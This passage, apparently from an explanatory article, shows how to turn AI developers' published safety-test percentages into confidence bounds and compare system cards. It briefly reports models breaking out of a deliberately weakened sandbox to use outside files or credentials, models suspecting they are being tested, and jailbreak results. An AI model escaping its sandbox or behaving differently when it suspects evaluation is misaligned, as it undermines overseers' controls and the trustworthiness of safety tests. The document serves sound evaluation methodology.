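The template has two rows for the bound, one for the Clopper–Pearson bound from the raw counts and one for a bound that allows for dependent prompts. Kaur separates them because Clopper–Pearson needs a whole number of independent tests, and an effective sample size usually isn't one. That reason is correct, but having two rows lets the developer quote the lower bound. If the 3,000 prompts in the running example were 300 requests, each in ten wordings, the first row would contain 0.0998% and the second could be as high as 0.99%. The published claim should use the bound in the second row.

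When a harm may be too rare for any practical test to detect, Kaur wants the developer to state that finding no harmful responses in testing can't certify the model for that category, and to name the other evidence that supports the release.

Another row records the strongest claim that the test supports, which the developer looks up on what Kaur calls a claims ladder. Each rung requires a minimum number of clean tests. For a harm rate of 0.1%, it takes 1,386 clean tests to halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as large, 2,995 to keep the chance of a false pass below 5%, and 4,602 to cut the same odds tenfold. The developer's 3,000 tests therefore reach the second rung but not the third. For a harm rate of 0.01%, the first rung takes 13,862 tests, so the developer can claim only the upper bound.

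### How much developers disclose

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one reported outcome in all nine had an exact numerator and denominator for a yes/no harm rate. It is presumably the Claude 2 figure of four prompts in 328, which Kaur analyses elsewhere in the paper.

Kaur calls this review preliminary and is developing the full audit separately. Kaur doesn't give the number of endpoints examined, so the finding can't be expressed as a share. The documents date from 2023 to May 2025, and developers may have improved since then.

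*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety testing, includes a table showing what evidence was available for a group of models. Sources at least partly reported capability scores for all of the models, a measure called ASR-1 for 70%, and one called ASR-100 for 20%. The names suggest attack success rates after one attempt and after 100. If so, readers can usually find out how often a single attempt succeeds, but seldom how often repeated attempts do. The models aren't a random sample, and the paper warns against reading the table as a measure of developers' performance.

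### Working back from a percentage

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% (± 0.29%) of requests that violate Anthropic's usage policy, so the harmful-response rate on these requests was 1.24%. Both rates are per response, and all the prompts were in English.

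That line has no counts, but a reader can estimate them from the margin. If the responses are independent, the harmful-response rate p has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), and solving for n gives

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{SE}^2}$$

The answer depends on whether ± 0.29% means one standard error or a 95% margin, which is 1.96 standard errors.

| Meaning of ± 0.29% | Implied responses | Implied harmful responses | Upper bound (95%, one-sided) |
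|---|---|---|---|
| 95% margin | about 5,600 | about 69 | 1.5% |
| One standard error | about 1,460 | about 18 | 1.8% |

Whether the ± figures are 95% margins or standard errors matters little for a bound, but it matters a lot for comparing the model's two modes. The harmful-response rate was 1.55% (± 0.46%) with standard thinking and 0.94% (± 0.36%) with extended thinking, where the model reasons at greater length before it responds. The gap is 0.61 percentage points, and the two ± figures combine to 0.58. If they are 95% margins, the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. If they are standard errors, chance alone would often produce a gap of that size.

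The overall margin of 0.29 is also exactly what you get by averaging the two modes as if they were independent. If Anthropic sent the same prompts in both modes, the results are probably correlated, because a request that gets a harmful response in one mode is more likely to get one in the other. With perfect correlation, the margin would be 0.41.

All these bounds take the judge's labels as correct and apply only to Anthropic's own mix of violating requests.

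A percentage is much harder to use without a margin of error. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on a later card, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 responded harmlessly to 99.78% of violating requests. The remaining 0.22% could be one harmful response in 455, which gives an upper bound of 1.04% on the harmful response rate, or 22 in 10,000, which gives 0.31%. The margin for Opus 4.1 suggests that Anthropic's tests use more than 455 responses, but readers shouldn't have to infer the sample size.

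The same commentary calls this test "saturated". The test can hardly distinguish between models with such low rates, since an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 0.22% and 0.11% would require about 17,000 prompts per model. The commentary therefore focuses more on refusals of harmless requests, which rose to 0.23% from 0.13% for Opus 4.1. A published harmful-response rate should be accompanied by the rate of such refusals, because a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful response.

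### Comparing one card with another

*Section 8*, a summary of the appendix to Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a harmless-response rate of 97.84% for that model. Across the cards, the reported harmful-response rate falls from 1.24% for Opus 4.1 to 0.22% for Opus 4.5, then rises to 2.16% for Mythos Preview.

Anthropic also changed the prompts. Between the previous model and Opus 4.1, it added policy areas and replaced a few prompts. For Mythos Preview it added a category on illegal and controlled substances, split one category and merged two others. An overall rate is an average over categories, so a new category can change it even if the model stays the same. Suppose a model has a harmful-response rate of 0.5% in each of ten equally weighted categories. Adding an eleventh with the same weight and a rate of 15% raises the average to 1.8%.

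The Mythos Preview card gives a fairer comparison, in which Mythos Preview's harmful-response rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. It is fairer only if both rates come from the same prompts, which is the first thing to check when comparing rates.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Claude Opus 5 in words. Opus 5.5 gave harmless single responses a little less often, and most of the difference came from the illegal substances category. To judge that claim, a reader needs the number of tests and failures for each model in that category. The summary also shows why Kaur wants one template per category of harm. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, and a single average would hide both changes.

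Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the additional safeguards it applies in production. A failure rate from that test applies to the model alone, and the product's rate may be lower. Readers need to know whether a published rate is for the model or the product.

### A percentage with a count

One recent figure comes close to a checkable claim, although it measures unsafe actions rather than harmful responses. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox (an isolated environment for running a model's actions) that it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, a model had to break out of the sandbox to finish the task. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios.

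If the number is 1,800, there are about 56 scenarios and the Clopper–Pearson bound is 3.9%. The bound applies only to scenarios of this kind, and it is too low if many of them share a template.

The counts also show which differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did the same in 3.3% of scenarios. The difference from 3.1% is about four scenarios, which is well within chance. Mythos 5.1 did it in 21%, and a drop from 21% to 3.1% is too large to be due to chance.

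Suspicion of being tested may also explain part of the drop. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model, expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI has the same problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes its finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Kaur's template and the table above should probably each add a row for the share of test transcripts in which the model showed that it suspected a test, though a model can also suspect one without showing it.

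### "Refused every request"

The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for challenging prompts, static jailbreaks and jailbreaks over several turns. These are different prompt distributions with different units, so a reader who quotes a figure has to say which one it came from. The word "static" is the most important to keep, because a low success rate for a fixed set of jailbreaks isn't evidence about attackers who adapt, as Nasr and colleagues showed by attacking 12 defences.

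The version matters as much as the distribution. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside test of the biological misuse risk of OpenAI's model. With the separate biological classifiers switched off, an early variant rarely refused requests in a benchmark about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused the task throughout. The variants had the same model checkpoint but different safeguards. A claim about "GPT-6.2 Astra" that didn't name the variant could therefore have been almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

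"Refused every request" is a zero-failure result, so a reader needs only the number of requests in the benchmark to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The 95% upper bound would be 5.8% with 50 independent requests and 0.6% with 500. SecureBio's summary leaves the detailed results to its full technical report, which a reader should check before repeating the phrase.

The updated variant was also tested on the benchmark that had exposed the problem. If OpenAI learned which requests had failed, the second result is weaker evidence than a clean result on new requests would be.

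OpenAI also adjusted the refusal boundaries of both GPT-6.2 models for high-risk requests, after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. Any rate measured before that adjustment describes a version that OpenAI didn't release. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is a good place to look for such revisions.

### Rewriting a weak claim

Suppose the developer in the running example announces that "the model produced no harmful output". This claim is too broad. "The model" could mean any version, with or without its filter. "Produced no harmful output" sounds like it covers all use, but the evidence is only 3,000 responses. "Harmful" here refers only to what the judge flagged.

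Adding "with 95% confidence, the rate is below 0.1%" would still be wrong if the judge misses some harmful responses. If it caught 40 of 50 confirmed ones, the bound is 0.185%, which the developer should round up. With invented details for the source, the version and the dates, an accurate claim would be:

> Between September 1 and 3, 2026, we tested version 4.2 of the assistant with the system prompt, temperature and safety filter that our users get. We drew 3,000 opening messages independently and at random from our log of English-language chats for August 2026, and collected one response to each. We fixed the size of the test in advance and tested no other version. Our automatic judge flagged none of the 3,000 responses as harmful under our usage policy. The judge flagged 40 of a separate set of 50 responses that people had confirmed as harmful. Allowing for such misses, we claim with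 95% confidence that the harmful-response rate for messages drawn from this log is below 0.19%. We did not test attackers who adapt their messages to get past our safeguards, so this figure does not bound how often they succeed. The claim expires on December 1, 2026, or earlier if we change the model, the system prompt or the filter.
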